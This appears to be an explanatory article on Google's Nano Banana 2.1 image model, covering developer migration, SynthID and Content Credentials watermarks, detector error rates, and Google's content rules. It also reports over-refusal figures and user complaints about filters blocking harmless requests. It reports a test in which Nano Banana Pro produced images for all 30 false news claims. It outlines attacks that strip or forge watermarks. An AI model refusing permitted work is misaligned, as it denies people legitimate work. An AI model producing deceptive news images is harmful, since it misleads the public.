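Routing would keep most apps running, but pictures in a long-running series might start to look different even if the app's code stayed the same. Plain prompts would cost half as much, and some complicated edits would cost more. Google hasn't said which method it will use for Nano Banana 2.

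### What developers need to change

The basic change is to replace the model name `gemini-3.1-flash-image` with `gemini-nano-banana-2.1`. Some developers will be changing the name for the second time in 2026, because Google retired the preview name, `gemini-3.1-flash-image-preview`, in June.

Apps that request thumbnails at the old 0.5K size also have to switch to 1K, or those requests may fail.

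Old randomness settings could also cause trouble. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July. Nano Banana 2.1 is based on that model, so developers should remove these settings and check whether the results still vary enough.

Requests that include a long document or conversation need testing too, because 2.1's input limit may be only half of its predecessor's.

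Developers can switch to Nano Banana 2.1 without rewriting their apps for the Interactions API at the same time. According to Tech Dev Notes, Google still supports the older generateContent method, though it now considers it legacy. Changing the model first and the method later would make it easier to find the cause of any problem.

The best time to compare the two models is while both are available, by sending the same prompts and reference images to each and checking the pictures, token counts and waiting times. Prompts written to work around Nano Banana 2's weaknesses may no longer be necessary, and some could make the results worse. If a set of illustrations depends on the old model's style, it would be safer to finish the set now than to wait for Google to announce a shutdown date.

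## How are its images labelled, and what limits its misuse?

Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in the images its AI models make, and in several products it also attaches a signed record called Content Credentials. Either label can show that an image came from Google's AI, but an image without them isn't necessarily real. Google also bans some kinds of content and filters requests. Despite these limits, Nano Banana Pro produced every false news image that testers asked for in an independent test.

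### The two labels

Images made with Nano Banana 2.1 should contain SynthID, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but software can detect. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google adds the pattern after the model has generated the image. One neural network, the encoder, adds the pattern, and another, the decoder, detects it. Because the system is separate from the image model, Google can use it with any image generator.

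The pattern can also hold a short code. In SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, the code is 136 bits long, enough for about 17 letters of plain text. It can identify a model or a customer, but it is too short to describe how someone made the picture.

Content Credentials hold much more information. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, describes them as an industry standard for recording how media was created and edited. The standard, from a coalition called C2PA, stores this record as metadata in the image file. The company that makes the image signs the record cryptographically, so software can tell if anyone has altered it since. But the metadata is separate from the pixels and can disappear when someone copies or re-saves the file, and Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip it by accident.

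The two labels complement each other because SynthID is more likely to still be in the image when the editor receives it, while Content Credentials would give the editor more information if they were still attached.

Google also watermarks edited images, so even a clear SynthID result doesn't prove that the event shown was invented. If a photographer took a real picture of the flood and asked 2.1 to brighten the sky, the detector would find Google's watermark in the edited picture.

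### Which products apply them

Gowal and colleagues say SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery, which would include pictures from 2.1 in every product. According to Tarre, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

It is less certain which images carry Content Credentials. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced them for Nano Banana Pro images in the Gemini app, Google Ads and Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. In August 2026, Google confirmed that Nano Banana images in Gemini and Flow keep both labels. This was before 2.1 came out, but the policy covered the whole Nano Banana family.

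| Product | SynthID | Content Credentials | Visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Flow | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| AI Mode in Search | Yes | Unconfirmed | Optional setting announced |
| Google Ads | Yes | Confirmed for Nano Banana Pro | — |
| Google Cloud | Yes | Confirmed for Nano Banana Pro | — |

The August announcement was mainly about a third label, the small visible mark on the picture. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* reports that users of Gemini and Flow can now turn it off, and that Search users will be able to later. The switch is under "Media watermark" in the Gemini app's settings. Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI generated media* adds that the switch doesn't work in countries where the law requires the mark.

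TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* quotes Google's explanation that it is "striking a balance here between creative control and safety". ChatGPT doesn't put visible marks on its images either. A visible mark never did much to stop a determined forger, but it did help people who weren't suspicious. Someone might make the station picture as a joke for friends who know it is fake, and a stranger might then share it as news. Without a visible mark, the people who see it next have no reason to check.

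### How to check a picture

The editor can upload the picture to Google's SynthID Detector at synthid.com. Google had limited the site to selected testers for more than a year before opening it to everyone on 7 October, the day after it released 2.1. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a standalone way to check for content from Google's AI or its partners' tools. According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, it accepts images, video and audio, and recognizes watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao. Apple is due to join them.

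People can also check an image in Google's Gemini app and, since May, in Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search, where Search Engine Journal reports that users can ask, "Is this made with AI?" Google was adding checks for Content Credentials at the same time. The earliest and largest copy of a picture is the best one to check, since it has probably lost the least information.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google deletes uploads once it returns the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, which matters to a journalist with a confidential source. Google also bars bulk queries. Gowal and colleagues mention query limits as a security measure, because an attacker can learn about a detector by querying it repeatedly. The ban also keeps researchers from using the site to count the AI images in a large sample, such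 as 50,000 election posts.

### How reliable is SynthID?

SynthID remained highly detectable after ordinary edits in Google's own test. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O and applied 30 common changes, including compression, rotation, filters, and added text and logos. They set each detector to flag about 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake. The table shows the share of marked images still detected by SynthID-O and by Meta's WAM, its closest rival in each of these tests.

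| Changes to the image | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| All types, varied strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All types, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

The results are limited because Google uses a different version of SynthID in its own products and chose both the changes tested and their strength. The test also covers accidental damage, which is much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack.

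To decide whether a picture is marked, the detector gives it a score and compares it with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. Gowal and colleagues describe a method that calculates

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of unmarked pictures and k is the number that score at least as high as the one being checked. If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score that high, p is 0.05%. This is below a 0.1% limit, so the detector would report a watermark. Google can also have it return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

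Even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, many of the detector's positive results can be wrong if few of the pictures the editor checks come from Google's AI. Suppose the newspaper checks 10,000 pictures a year and 100 of them come from Google's AI. The detector would find nearly all 100 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so 91% of its positive results would be right. If only 10 of the pictures came from Google's AI, about half of the positive results would be wrong. These figures assume that the public detector has the same error rate as the one in the paper.

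The code inside the watermark is more fragile than the watermark. When images were altered at the greatest strength, SynthID-O recovered 98.07% of the bits. If errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right in only about 7% of images. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged images and Google can store the code with some repetition to correct mistakes. Still, the detector may often detect a watermark with confidence but fail to identify which model or customer the image came from.

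Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks impractical at scale. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that they had defeated SynthID on about 79% of the images they tried, a figure Google disputed. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Google's 99.72%, which measured resistance to everyday editing rather than to attacks.

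An attacker might also want to add a false SynthID mark to a genuine photograph of the flooded station, so that the railway company could dismiss it as AI-generated. Google tries to prevent this by making each watermark pattern depend on the image's content, so that a pattern copied from one image shouldn't work on another. It has also explored keeping a compact fingerprint of each image it generates, which would let it check a suspicious mark against its records.

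Google can improve the detector at any time, but it can't strengthen the watermarks in pictures that people have already downloaded.

### Why a missing watermark doesn't make an image real

If the detector finds nothing, the station picture may still be fake. Someone could have made it with a generator from a company outside the SynthID group, or with an open model that adds no watermark. The watermark could also have been damaged or removed. Gowal and colleagues add that Google can choose not to mark some images, such as those that are almost a single color.

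A negative result is only weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose the editor thinks there is a 50% chance that the picture is AI-generated, and the detector recognizes 30% of the AI images in circulation. After a negative result, the chance falls only to about 41%. The editor would learn more by calling the station or finding a photograph taken from another angle.

Content Credentials can sometimes help show that a photograph is genuine, because some cameras and phones sign a picture when they take it. But most real photographs have no such record, so its absence doesn't show whether a picture is genuine.

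Gowal and colleagues don't expect SynthID alone to solve misinformation or impersonation, and they argue that other companies and governments need to adopt compatible tools. They also leave images that are only partly watermarked as a problem for future work. A real photograph of the station with an AI-generated flood pasted into it would be one example.

### What Google forbids, and how it tests the models

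Google DeepMind applies a standard set of content rules to its Gemini models. As listed in the Nano Banana 2 model card, they prohibit child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, and dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide.

That list doesn't mention elections or edits of real people, but Google's separate Prohibited Use Policy covers both in part. It bans impersonation meant to deceive, sexual images of people made without their consent, and misleading claims about democratic processes. People may still edit photographs of themselves and others, one of the model's main uses.

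Rules about deception are harder to enforce than rules about nudity because they depend on the user's intent. The same request for a picture of a politician in a prison uniform could come from someone making a magazine cartoon or someone faking an arrest photo to publish the night before an election.

To limit misuse, Google filters the training data, trains the model to avoid harmful output and adds filters to the finished products. It tested Nano Banana 2 through automated tests during development, attacks by specialist teams, checks by people outside the development team and a review before release. Google DeepMind says the tests also covered child safety and how the model represents different groups of people. It didn't publish failure rates in the Nano Banana 2 model card, so outsiders can't tell how often harmful requests got through.

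Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives numerical results from automated tests comparing Nano Banana 2.1's base model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Test | Change, in percentage points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to text | −1.35 | Better |
| Unsafe replies across languages | −5.45 | Better |
| Unsafe replies to images | 0 | Unchanged |
| Tone of refusals | −3.31 | Worse |
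| Unjustified refusals | +0.25 | Slightly worse |

The improvement across languages could matter for 2.1, since a filter that works only in English would be easy to get around. But these figures are changes, not failure rates, so a drop of 5.45 points could mean a fall from 6% to about half a percent, or from 40% to about 35%. Gemini 3.6 Flash also produces only text, so even the test with images measures what it writes about a picture, and a model that refuses to describe how to do something harmful might still draw it.

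Gemini 3.6 Flash met the child safety thresholds set by Google's own experts. So did its predecessor, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*. Specialist testers outside the development team also found no "egregious concerns" in areas beyond the written rules. Google's remaining safety assessment covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, which have little to do with fake photographs.

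### The false-news test

In December 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked Nano Banana Pro for images supporting 30 false claims that had spread online. The claims were about subjects such as politicians, public health and well-known brands. The model produced images for all 30.

Thirty prompts are enough to conclude fairly confidently that the model rarely refuses this kind of request. If it refused 10% of such prompts, it would produce all 30 images only about 4% of the time. The test doesn't show how often people make requests like these, or how many viewers would believe the pictures. NewsGuard also already knew the claims were false, while a model would often have to check the news to find that out.

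Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on 2.1. It could do better, because it has a newer base model and Google may have changed its filters. But even if 2.1 refuses a few more requests, misuse could be worse in practice, because 2.1 is much cheaper than Pro (thirty false images at 1K would cost about a dollar) and better at keeping people consistent across several images.

Repeating the test would be inexpensive and take perhaps a day. A good version would run the same 30 prompts on Pro and 2.1 in both the Gemini app and the API, whose filters may differ. It would also include true claims, to show whether a model that refuses false claims can distinguish them from true ones or refuses news topics in general.

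### Do the filters refuse too much?

The Reddit users who complained that 2.1 refuses harmless requests may be right, even if the model also makes false news images too readily. A filter can recognize bare skin or blood in a picture, so it may block a swimwear advertisement or a medical diagram by mistake. It has nothing to detect in a generated picture of a flooded railway station, because that picture becomes harmful only when someone presents it as real.

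Unjustified refusals rose too little in Gemini 3.6 Flash to explain many complaints. An increase of 0.25 percentage points would mean 25 more refusals in 10,000 borderline text requests, and most requests aren't borderline. Any large increase in Nano Banana 2.1 would more likely come from its own training or the filters around it.

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those while blocking 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, more than ten times as many. Loosening the filter would block fewer harmless requests but let through more harmful ones. A large number of false refusals is easy to justify in a filter for child sexual abuse material, but not in one that blocks battle scenes for history lessons.

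### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. Using SynthID and Content Credentials together is a reasonable way to meet that duty because each covers a weakness of the other, so products that use only SynthID have a weaker case for compliance.

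The duty applies from 2 August 2026, but a deal EU lawmakers reached in May gave generators already on the market by then until 2 December to comply. Nano Banana 2.1 came out in October, so it should have complied from the start, though Google might have argued that it was only an update to an older product and so also had until 2 December. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

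Article 50 also applies to some of the model's users. A business that publishes a realistic fake image of a real person, place or event has to disclose that the image is artificial, with lighter requirements for satire and art. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure, so an invisible watermark isn't enough. An advertising agency that turns off Google's visible mark may therefore need to add its own label. Individuals who post such images for purely personal reasons don't have this duty under the Act.

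California's AI Transparency Act, also due to take effect on 2 August, requires large providers to offer a free detection tool, include a hidden label and give users the option of a visible one. Google's current approach closely matches these requirements. Some countries require the visible label. India, for example, introduced rules in February 2026 for prominent labels on synthetic media, so it may be one of the places where Google's new switch doesn't work.
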